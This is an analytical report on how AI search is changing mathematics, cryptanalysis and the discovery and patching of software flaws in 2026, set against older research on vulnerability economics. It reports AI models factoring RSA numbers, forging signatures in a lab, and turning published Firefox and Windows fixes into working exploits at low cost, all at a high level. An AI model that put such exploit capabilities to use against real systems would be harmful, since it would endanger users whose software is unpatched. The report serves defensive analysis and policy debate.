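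The agents may also have had a hint about where to look. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working toward the same result with AI tools, and had posted proofs for two related systems of equations a day earlier. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says an investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he had typed into its coding tool. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours leave out part of the search, because knowing that one approach is promising saves a searcher from trying many others. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the equations can also break down with no outside force, as Tao described on his blog.

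The second result concerns the kind of problem that Heule and his colleagues gave their solver. In 3-SAT, a computer has to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. Better methods had reduced this to roughly 1.3^n, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis there was a fixed number b greater than 1 such that no method could do better than b^n.

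The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm, found by its AI, that beats b^n for every b above 1 once n is large enough. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the proof came with a machine-checked version in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many results stating that a problem has no fast solution relied on the hypothesis and have now lost that support. Because the speedup is guaranteed only for large n, the theorem alone doesn't make a solver faster on problems of practical size. It also doesn't settle whether P equals NP, the larger question of whether problems like 3-SAT have truly efficient solutions.

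Anthropic also refuted the hypothesis. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release. Experts had failed to answer the question for decades, and then two companies answered it in the same month. One coincidence isn't enough to estimate a rediscovery rate, but it suggests that a difficult discovery may not stay exclusive for long once several groups have similar models.

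### More proofs than people can understand

People can use Lean to confirm that a theorem is true without knowing why it is true. In November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, that he had built with Claude over about 41 days. *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) says the Lean version is 17 million lines long and that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the argument in human-readable form. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet have the ideas they usually want from a proof, which they could use elsewhere.

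The same shortage of human attention affects ordinary research. Gusev and Bernal Neira told groups of AI agents to make progress in several fields of science and optimization, without giving them any ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers would need at least several months to review them. The researchers found no major scientific error in what they had checked so far. They also cite Tao's argument that the bottleneck in mathematics is moving from finding arguments to verifying them, explaining them and getting other mathematicians to accept them. Lean speeds up verification, but it can't check whether a theorem is interesting, new or clearly explained.

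STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for this reason. Its committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so careless work can damage their reputations. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

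The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions each. In November 2026, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665, despite the new limits. The list doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI, but the number of theorists did not double in a year. Some may also have submitted work earlier than they otherwise would have. The committee now has about twice as many papers to judge, and checking that a paper's proofs are correct, which a Lean certificate could do, is only part of judging it.

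Someone who wants to use a result may not need to understand it. A mathematician gains little from a theorem that nobody can explain, but a thief can use a code-breaking method without knowing why it works.

### Finds that weaken encryption

Most theorems are harmless. The main exceptions are in cryptography, much of which relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In RSA, a widely used system nearly 50 years old, the public key includes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. As Scientific American explains, anyone who recovers the primes can read the messages they protect. No one has proved that recovering them must be hard. A searcher can also check a proposed pair with certainty and almost no computation by multiplying the two primes together.

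The published number's size in bits determines how hard it is to factor. People have known for years that 1024 bits is too few to rely on, and most systems now use at least 2048. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number, the second record in 16 days.

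Google DeepMind announced in November that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. One makes it easier to forge digital signatures, which computers use to confirm that a message or a piece of software came from the right source. The other would make it easier to factor many keys together. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) stresses that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

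*Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agents forged a signature in a laboratory test with computing equivalent to 391 years on one processor core. An earlier group had needed 1,380 years for the same key in September. Most of the reduction came from better code and organization. The agents took less than four days, compared with five months for the earlier group. However, they worked against a simulated device under conditions that many real systems don't allow.

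DeepMind has calculated, but not tested, how much computation factoring many keys together would save. After preparatory work that takes about as much computation as breaking one key, each further key would take about a thirtieth of the usual amount. Breaking a hundred keys would then take about four times as much computation as breaking one, instead of a hundred times. This could matter for old keys that are each worth too little to attack alone, like the small programs that attackers used to ignore. But breaking one key usually takes at least 500,000 core-years, so even a thirtieth of that is more than 16,000 core-years per key, which few organizations could afford.

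These results make it more urgent to replace 1024-bit RSA keys, which is already overdue. The US standards body NIST bars new signatures with these keys but lets systems check old ones, so a device that still accepts them could one day accept a forgery. Owners can't repair RSA itself, so they have to change the keys and every system that relies on them. Replacing a key also doesn't protect old messages that an attacker has already recorded and could read after breaking that key.

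Searching before a system is in use avoids this problem. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its researchers, working with Mythos Preview, had found an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK. HAWK was still a candidate for a new signature standard meant to withstand future quantum computers, so its designers and NIST learned of the weakness before the public depended on it.

Systems already in use may have weaknesses too. On December 2, US security agencies said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government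 encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they also advised businesses to switch quickly.

The replacements also rest on unproved assumptions. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic about papers the company had released two days before the warning. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that is faster in theory against the mathematics behind two of the new standards, but only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic still considers both standards among the strongest available, though it has less long-term confidence in the type of mathematics they share. Three other papers increased its confidence in a related type with less internal structure, so a search that fails to break a system can be useful evidence for choosing the next one.

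## Software flaws: how many there are and whether they run out

The number of software flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the 2025 total (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026). All three views of cheap search predict such a surge, so it isn't evidence for one over another, but they differ on what follows. If expensive search was a safeguard, we would expect many of the new finds to be in neglected programs and attackers to use them. If finding flaws was seldom the hard part of an attack, attacks should rise much less than finds. If cheap search favours defenders, new finds should eventually become rare in programs whose maintainers keep fixing flaws, because the flaws run out.

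The last prediction depends on how many flaws there are. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching by both sides favours defenders only once defenders have found a large share of the flaws. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether flaws are scarce enough for defenders to do this.

### Rescorla's objection

In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned the usual reason for hunting flaws, which is that a defender who reports one keeps an attacker from using it in secret. Publishing a fix also tells every attacker about the flaw, and many users install fixes late or never. Let C_pub be the cost of the attacks that follow publication, C_priv the cost of the secret attacks that come first if an attacker finds the flaw, and p the chance that an attacker would have found it. Reporting the flaw costs users C_pub. Keeping quiet costs them nothing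 if no attacker finds it, and both kinds of attack if one does, because somebody eventually notices the secret attacks and the flaw becomes public anyway. Reporting therefore reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

p has to be above 50% if secret attacks would do as much damage as public ones, and above 80% if they would do a quarter as much.

Rescorla suspected that p, the chance that someone else would find the same flaw, was small. If a program has a huge number of flaws and searchers come across them in random order, two searchers will rarely find the same one. Fixing a single flaw then makes little difference, since an attacker can find another. But if there are few flaws, discoveries should slow down as they run out, so Rescorla looked for a slowdown. He took data from a US government database on four operating systems released between 1996 and 2000, including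 Windows NT 4.0 and FreeBSD 4.0, and found no clear slowdown in any of them. He also pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs in a way that he knew would exaggerate any decline. Even then, he estimated that finding half of the flaws took at least two and a half years.

The four systems had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws each, so the tests could easily have missed a real decline. Rescorla also had no measure of how hard people were searching, so a steady rate of finds could mean that the supply of flaws was nearly endless, or that flaws were running out while more people searched for them. He limited his argument to routine finds of familiar kinds of flaw, and thought research on automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. Under his formula, the case for reporting is also stronger when users get fixes quickly, because that lowers C_pub.

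One reader, Thor Lancelot Simon, objected in an online discussion of the paper that the flaws he found were ones other people were likely to find too. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was "certainly an open question".

### Old code in OpenBSD

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter tested the idea with better data in *Milk or Wine*. The database Rescorla used often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, which made old flaws look new. Ozment and Schechter instead went through OpenBSD's source code history by hand to find when each flaw had entered the code. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority, so if the discovery of flaws wasn't slowing down there, it probably wasn't in other systems either.

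People reported 140 flaws in OpenBSD between May 1998 and November 2005, and 87 of these were already in the version released at the start of that period. Ozment and Schechter concentrated on these old flaws, since later programming could not add to them. They counted 58 reports of old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance. They fitted a statistical model to the dates and estimated that people had found about 68% of the old flaws by the end, which would leave about 42 still to be found. But the decline was slow, and half of the reported old flaws had survived for more than two and a half years after the starting version came out.

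This is the best early evidence that flaws can run out, but Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure search effort either, and researchers may have lost interest in the old code. The estimate of 42 also assumes that people keep searching in much the same way, so it leaves out flaws that the methods of the time had almost no chance of finding. The 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026 was in OpenBSD for most of the period studied and for two decades afterwards.

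Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the work to 263 flaws from 22 years of OpenBSD and 1,630 from nine years of Firefox. The number of known flaws per million lines of code fell over time in both programs, although new code did not become reliably cleaner. Shi and colleagues warned that the latest versions might look better than they were, because people had not had time to find all their flaws. Later discoveries can change the count substantially. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026 alone, about a quarter as many as Shi and colleagues collected for the nine years up to 2020. The two counts may not use the same definition of a flaw, and some of the 423 may be in code written since 2020.

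### How often two people find the same flaw

The rediscovery rate is the chance per year that someone else independently finds the same flaw. It is directly relevant to Rescorla's p and to governments that keep flaws secret for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even a government acting in good faith would seldom decide to disclose them.

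The best-known low estimate of how often outsiders find a flaw that someone already holds in secret comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study. Ablon and Bogart got rare access to records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, kept by a private exploit-building group they call BUSBY. For each exploit, they checked whether anyone outside the group had since made the underlying flaw public. They estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw is made public. A quarter last no more than a year and a half, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

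Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published a much higher estimate in the same year. They collected more than 4,300 flaws from the public records of software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and looked for any that more than one person had reported. They concluded that people independently find 15% to 20% of flaws at least twice within a year.

The two studies compare different searchers. Herr and his co-authors counted matches between people who report flaws to the same software makers, often using similar tools and hoping for the same rewards. Ablon and Bogart compared a secretive group, BUSBY, with everyone who publishes, and they suggest that the two look for different flaws in different ways. BUSBY also kept only flaws that it could exploit. If a foreign spy agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, Ablon and Bogart would have counted the flaw as unknown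 to others, so their figure leaves out flaws that both BUSBY and another group kept secret.

The estimated disclosure rate also depends on the method of calculation. If the risk of disclosure is the same every year, an average life of 6.9 years means that about 13.5% of exploits would become public each year, more than twice the 5.76% that Ablon and Bogart report. Part of the gap may arise because the 5.76% is a median, which a few years with unusually many disclosures hardly affect, and because they based the average life on only 127 of the exploits. They left out, for example, flaws in abandoned products and flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code.

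Small differences in the yearly rate of rediscovery add up. At 5.76% a year, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within five years is about 26%. At 15% to 20% a year, it is between 56% and 67%. If we use these chances for p in Rescorla's formula, then at the low rate, reporting a flaw is justified only if secret attacks would do nearly three times as much damage as public ones. At the higher rates, they need to do only half to four-fifths as much. However, neither study measured how often attackers rediscover flaws, and many of the people who find a flaw a second time are defenders. Sistany also points out that finding a flaw first achieves less than it seems to if someone else would have found it anyway.

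The rediscovery rate alone doesn't prove that flaws are plentiful or scarce. A low rate could mean that there are many flaws, but Ablon and Bogart say it could also mean that flaws are very hard to find. A high rate could arise because some flaws are much easier to find than others, so searchers may keep finding the same few hundred easy ones while thousands of hard ones remain. Rescorla allowed for this in his paper, and it would explain why people often report the same flaw twice in programs that never seem to run out of new ones.

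Both estimates also predate widespread access to the same AI models. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, which has billions of installations, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that the project receives duplicate reports because several people run the same tools on curl. Flaws that popular models find easily are therefore probably rediscovered more often now than in 2017. If attackers use those models too, Rescorla's p is higher for these flaws and the case for fixing them is stronger.

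### Whether reading code avoids the cost of fuzzing

When some flaws are much harder to find than others, a search slows down long before it has found everything. Böhme and Falk showed in 2020 that a fuzzer needs exponentially more machines to keep finding new flaws in a fixed time. Suppose the easiest flaw in a program causes a crash on one random input in a million, the next on one in two million, the next on one in four million, and so on. One machine that tries a billion inputs a day will find, on average, about ten flaws in the first day. A thousand machines will find that many in about a minute and a half, but only about twenty by the end of the day.

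Heavy fuzzing by a program's maintainers gives it some protection, because an attacker with a similar fuzzer needs many times the maintainers' computing power to find a flaw they have missed.

A searcher that reads the code can get around this protection. Suppose a flaw causes trouble only when four bytes of the input match a fixed value. A random guess is right about once in 4.3 billion tries, but anyone who reads the code can see the value. Fuzzers have ways to handle simple cases like this. They do much worse when a flaw depends on several parts of a program interacting in an unusual order, or when it causes no crash. That is probably why Mythos Preview still found so many flaws in FFmpeg and Firefox after years of fuzzing.

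Reading code probably has diminishing returns too, but it is harder to say how fast they set in. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD produced several dozen findings, but the total doesn't show whether the last hundred runs found as much as the first hundred. If the last hundred found almost nothing new, the model was close to the limit of what it could find, but if they found nearly as much, paying for more runs would have uncovered many more flaws.

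### The record for 2026

Firefox has the clearest record, because AI companies have searched it several times and published the results. The figures for the first two models in the table come from *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*. The figure for the third comes from OpenAI, as reported in EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

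| Time | Model | Firefox flaws | Severity, as rated by Mozilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 14 high |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 271 | 180 high |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 | High |

Opus 4.6 found its 22 flaws in two weeks. The jump to 271 shows how many flaws people and weaker tools had missed. About two-thirds of the flaws were of high severity in both cases, so the larger set did not have a greater share of trivial ones. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws after Mozilla had spent months searching Firefox with AI and fixing the results, so Mozilla clearly had not found them all. But the lower count is not evidence that only a third as many flaws remained, because a different company ran a different model on a newer version of Firefox, perhaps for a longer or shorter time.

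The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and Android phones, shows a steeper rise. Public databases give each disclosed flaw a CVE number. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that each kernel release from version 6.9 to 6.19 had around 500 of these flaws, rising to about 1,000 from version 7.0 and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. AI tools found most of the recent ones. The great majority are minor or affect obsolete hardware and features. In response, the maintainers have deleted some old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an early digital telephone standard, which together contained dozens of flaws. Deleting unneeded code also removes its undiscovered flaws, without anyone having to search for them.

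In Stenberg's account, the reports curl receives have changed more in quality than in number. At first, AI brought a flood of invented reports, including made-up crashes in functions that did not exist, and curl stopped paying rewards for flaws at the start of February 2026. The reports kept coming, but most were now technically sound. They also tended to describe less serious problems, and many described ordinary bugs that posed no security risk. This could mean that the worst flaws in a very carefully examined program are running out, or that people now report minor problems they would once have ignored.

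By contrast, Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports a September analysis by Google in which flaws found by AI were more likely than others to allow remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run commands on somebody else's machine over a network. Such flaws are among the most dangerous. AI may be especially good at finding them, or people may be pointing AI at the parts of programs that handle data from strangers.

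### What the counts mix together

A rising count of reported flaws can mean that tools have improved or that more people are searching. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and 21 for Tomcat, a program for running websites. In both projects, the number of people contributing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, examined a decade of flaws and concluded that circumstances outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than code quality does. For instance, searchers' familiarity with a program could make its flaws easier to find without increasing their number.

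New code brings new flaws. The Firefox that GPT-6 Cyber searched in November contained seven months of code written after Mythos Preview searched it in April. AI also helps people write software faster, so the total number of flaws could keep rising even if every old program were getting safer.

Counting rules also differ. Of the 263 OpenBSD flaws that Shi and colleagues collected, 136 had no CVE number, so a count of CVE numbers would have missed more than half. For Firefox, a single CVE number sometimes covered several flaws. Microsoft's monthly security update for June 2026 listed 571 flaws, only 208 of them in the company's own list, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*. The total of 571 may not be comparable with the 118 flaws listed for May, because the two may have been counted differently.

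The number of reports also differs from the number of flaws. According to TechSpot, the kernel's maintainers received two or three security reports a week two years ago and now receive between five and ten a day, an increase of more than tenfold. The number of flaws per release only tripled. The two figures don't cover the same things, but duplicates and false alarms probably account for some of the difference. In an extreme example that Stenberg quotes from the company Contrast Security, an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review them, at half an hour each, cost $128,000, not including the cost of fixing any flaws.

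### A test for depletion

A better test would hold everything constant except the number of flaws left. Researchers would search one version of a program with one model for a fixed number of runs, fix the flaws they found, and repeat the search on the otherwise unchanged code. Suppose three searches find 100, 60 and 36 flaws. Each search is then finding 40% of what remains, and if that continues, the model will find 250 flaws in total, with 54 still to come. If the searches instead find 100, 98 and 97, far more flaws remain than the searches have found.

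The first pattern would still give only a minimum. The hardest flaws come last, so later sweeps would probably find a smaller share of what remains, and the true total would be above 250. The estimate would also cover only flaws that this model can find, and another model might find many more in a program where this one finds almost none.

Researchers can also estimate the total number of flaws by comparing two independent searches of the same code. If two teams each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, each team has found half of the other's flaws. That suggests each has found about half of all the flaws, for a total of about 200. If only two are the same, the estimate is 5,000. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is too low if both teams find the easy flaws, and too high if their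 tools find different kinds. AISLE's report that different tools' findings barely overlap could therefore mean that there are very many flaws, or only that the tools find different kinds.

None of the 2026 series described here is a test of this kind. Both the model and the code changed from each Firefox search to the next. The kernel figures combine the effects of new releases, better tools and more searchers. Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD study still comes closest, because it followed a fixed set of old flaws, but the searchers' methods and effort could vary throughout. A company that has already run a model a thousand times on one program could do the test for about what the original campaign cost. Publishing the number of new finds in each batch of runs would cost almost nothing.

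### Will discovery decline?

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described how he and his students had searched the Linux kernel with AI. Using older GPT models, they found around 300 flaws, compared with the 479 that Mythos had reportedly found. They found about 600 after organizing the models' work into a sequence of steps, as they understood Mythos's users to have done, and about 1,000 after training the models on the features of known flaws. Better methods more than tripled the number of flaws found, although the team never had the strongest model. As long as such improvements continue, a program that seems to have few flaws left may have more that a better search would find.

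In WeLiveSecurity's report on the conference, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET argues that the discovery of flaws will eventually decline. People could never have examined all the software of the past thirty years, but AI might. After that, only a better model could find anything new in old programs. Developers can also run the same models on new software before release, so that fewer flaws reach users. Anscombe admits that this may be "misplaced optimism", and that the Arizona results show AI search is still improving.

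The argument works best for maintained programs that change slowly. It does not establish how long the decline would take. If models improve every few months, each new one could start another wave of discoveries before the last has finished.

By November, people close to the problem disagreed about how far along the surge was. Hendrix and Faler cite a report that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the number of AI-prompted fixes had peaked. Five days later, another report quoted Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, as saying that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away. Torvalds was talking about one project and Clinton about software in general, including critical infrastructure, so both could be right. Stenberg expects the surge to slow eventually, but he expects better tools and more reports before then.

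A fall in the public count would not prove that flaws are running out. The Arizona team found flaws faster than it could write them up with proposed fixes, so many of them were not yet in any public total. If other teams have the same backlog, the count partly measures how fast people can process flaws, and it could level off while the models keep finding more.

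## Whether flaws are fixed faster than they are used

After somebody finds a flaw, it stays dangerous until every affected machine runs a version without it. Maintainers have to confirm the flaw, rank it against their other work, write and test a fix, and release it, often for several older versions as well as the newest. Then users or their IT departments have to install it. Automated search gives maintainers more flaws to handle, but the slowest of these steps limits how many get fixed.

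### From report to repair

Checking removes most of what a search produces. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which Microsoft and GitHub, which hosts open-source code, cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most one finding in 20 became a report.

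Most maintainers have no such help. Michael Catanzaro works on GNOME, a Linux desktop system that relies heavily on volunteers. Catanzaro (2026), in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, writes that most AI-written vulnerability reports are now good, though they tend to be long and often exaggerate the danger. But a scan of one GNOME project can find about 100 security flaws, which can overwhelm volunteers even if the reports are good. A proposed fix helps only somewhat, because somebody has to review it. Some GNOME maintainers have banned AI-written reports. Catanzaro thinks this is a mistake, since nearly all vulnerability reports now come from AI and attackers will run the same scans.

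To rank a flaw, maintainers have to guess how likely attackers are to use it, and automated search can make those guesses out of date. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview 21 flaws in the core of Windows that Microsoft had recently fixed. Microsoft had rated 14 of them as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14 and used one of the "unlikely" flaws to take full control of a test machine. Triggering a flaw usually just crashes the machine, so most of the ratings may still be right, but Microsoft based them on what human researchers can do.

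AI has also become better at writing fixes. Sistany cites research systems that produce a plausible patch for more than 80% of the flaws in standard test sets. A plausible patch stops the known way of triggering the flaw and passes the program's existing tests. The flaws in these test sets are the easiest kind to repair, because somebody has already located them and learned to trigger them. Sistany argues that most of the expense comes from working out what else a change might affect, adapting it to older versions, scheduling releases and getting customers to upgrade. He has found no published breakdown of these costs, and says his argument fails if writing the patch turns out to be the largest cost.

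### Remediation coverage

To measure whether repair keeps up with discovery, Sistany uses remediation coverage:

coverage = flaws fixed / flaws identified.

He wants companies to calculate it each time they release a product. A flaw counts as identified once somebody has confirmed it, ruled out duplicates and established that it affects the release. It counts as fixed only if it is gone from the product. A workaround doesn't count, because the company is still shipping the flaw.

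Suppose a scanner raises 1,000 alarms about a new product. Engineers confirm 200 separate flaws and fix 120 of them before release. Coverage is 120/200, or 60%, and the company ships the product with 80 known flaws. The table compares this with two possible outcomes of buying a better AI scanner and hiring more engineers.

| Case | Flaws identified | Flaws fixed | Coverage | Known flaws shipped |
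|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 200 | 120 | 60% | 80 |
| AI scanner, all of the code | 400 | 180 | 45% | 220 |
| AI scanner, half of the code | 200 | 180 | 90% | 20 |

With the AI scanner, the company fixes 60 more flaws, so the product is probably safer than before, even though coverage falls. Coverage therefore measures how far repair has fallen behind discovery, not how safe the product is. That gap matters more when attackers can find the same flaws with a similar scanner.

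The last row shows how a company can improve its figure by searching less. The company fixes the same number of flaws as in the row above and its product is no safer, but it reports twice the coverage. Sistany knows about this weakness and recommends that companies always publish the figure together with what they scanned and how.

### The flaws that remain

A company that fixes 60% of its known flaws may remove less than 60% of the danger. Engineers weigh a flaw's severity against the work needed to fix it, so they tend to fix the easy ones first. Sistany argues that the harder ones are often in the basic design of a system. For example, one service may accept any instruction from another without checking who sent it. Engineers might have to change every program that relies on this arrangement, and an attacker who exploits it might reach all of those programs.

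In the example with the old scanner, suppose 40 of the 200 flaws are design flaws of this kind and 160 are simpler. The engineers fix 120 flaws: 112 simple ones and eight design flaws. Design flaws then rise from 20% of the flaws found to 40% of those that remain (32 of 80).

Sistany also gives a counterexample. A parser is the part of a program that reads incoming data, such as a web page or an image. A memory flaw in a parser that handles data from strangers is usually easy to fix, yet attackers pay a lot for it because they can reach it easily. A dangerous flaw is therefore not always hard to fix, and Sistany claims only that the remainder leans toward design flaws. He offers no measurements, and companies don't publish the lists needed to check this.

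Those lists are also a hazard, because an attacker who obtained a company's list of confirmed, unfixed flaws would not have to search for them. Many companies keep this list in the same system as their ordinary bug reports.

### Repair capacity

No software maker publishes its coverage at release, so the best figures come from the organizations that install fixes. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which Sistany cites, organizations fully repaired 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Organizations left 16% of the flaws untouched, up from 12%, and only partly repaired the rest, more than half of the total, which left some machines exposed.

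Organizations have the most reason to fix these flaws, because attackers are already using them and a fix usually exists. The decline also came before Mythos Preview and the surge of discoveries in 2026, so repair teams were already falling behind.

Teams weren't working more slowly. Qualys, a security company that contributed data to the Verizon report, found that the median time to close a detected flaw stayed at nine days, counting only flaws that teams closed. But detections of catalogued flaws, counted separately for each affected machine, grew 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. If we apply Verizon's percentages to those totals, teams repaired about 137 million, up 22% from 112 million. This estimate is rough because Verizon's percentages may not count flaws machine by machine.

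何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, reports that the Firefox team spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. Ajit Varma, who heads Firefox, is fairly optimistic that AI is advancing at a pace that lets his engineers repair flaws before attackers use them. But Firefox has paid staff, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave it free use of their models. A volunteer project with only two people can't shift as much labor to security.

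Large users also have to find more staff. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos found, and that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update in July.

Software makers have responded by releasing fixes more often. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes an announcement from Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, that it is moving to a two-week release cycle for its kernel. Canonical also aims to offer a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public. Sistany's measure would not count these workarounds, though a good one can protect users while they wait for a fix.

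Faster releases leave less time for testing. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, which manages US air traffic. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that linked the outages to hurried patching. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned the same month that the large number of flaws found by AI could cause more outages. An organization that has just had an outage may test its next update for longer, which gives attackers more time to use the flaws it fixes.

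### From a published fix to an attack

The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. During this time the fix can help attackers, because anyone who studies what changed may work out what was wrong. Working out the flaw used to take an expert days or weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which spread through Windows machines around the world, came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. Xiao and colleagues cite an analysis from 2020 in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

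AI has made it much faster and cheaper to build exploits from published fixes. Given 18 published Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. Mozilla had published the fix behind that first exploit 18 days before the Firefox release that included the fix. The Firefox exploits worked against one component running by itself, without the browser's other defences, so they were not complete attacks on users. In the Windows test, where the model had no source code to read, it built eight exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

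In October 2026, Epoch AI tested the whole Firefox browser using GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Ament and colleagues gave the model only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It produced working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Just visiting a malicious page could have exposed a user's private files and saved passwords. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing to produce, and the fastest took 12 hours.

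The $1,000 doesn't include setup costs. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment, which is at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. But an attacker would pay for setup only once, and each later attack would cost closer to $1,000. By contrast, nobody could have reliably repeated the success of the $50 run that found the OpenBSD flaw.

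The study also has two limits. First, the attacks on the newest versions relied partly on a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on October 27 after Epoch AI reported it, which should make such attacks harder. Second, Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and they all failed. Ament and colleagues don't find these failures very reassuring, since a stronger open-weight model or better instructions might succeed.

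Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Suppose each fix becomes public at a random moment during the week and goes out in the next release. If building an attack takes two days, the attack is ready before the release for five out of seven fixes. If it takes 12 hours, the attack is ready first for 93% of them. Many users then take some time to install the update. On Windows, even Microsoft's automatic service for organizations typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of machines and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

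Software makers could avoid part of this risk by keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend. Mozilla already restricts its discussions of security bugs until most users have the update, as Braun and Kerschbaumer explain. But Firefox is open source, and in the versions that Epoch AI attacked, the changed code was public before the release. Secrecy also works less well than it used to, because Mythos Preview could learn from Windows fixes without seeing any source code.

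Exploits that are easier to create strengthen Rescorla's old objection to reporting flaws, because they increase the damage from attacks that follow publication (C_pub in his formula). Quick updates reduce that damage, but only for the users who receive them.

### Attacks with flaws that AI found

There is good evidence that criminals have used AI to find a new flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the two-factor authentication exploit that Google disclosed in May. Several criminal groups were planning to use it on many victims at once, and Google believes it may have stopped them. Google has high confidence that AI helped find the flaw and build the exploit, because the attackers' code had the tidy, textbook style typical of a language model and included an invented severity score. The flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which a fuzzer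 would probably have missed, and an attacker needed a valid password to exploit it.

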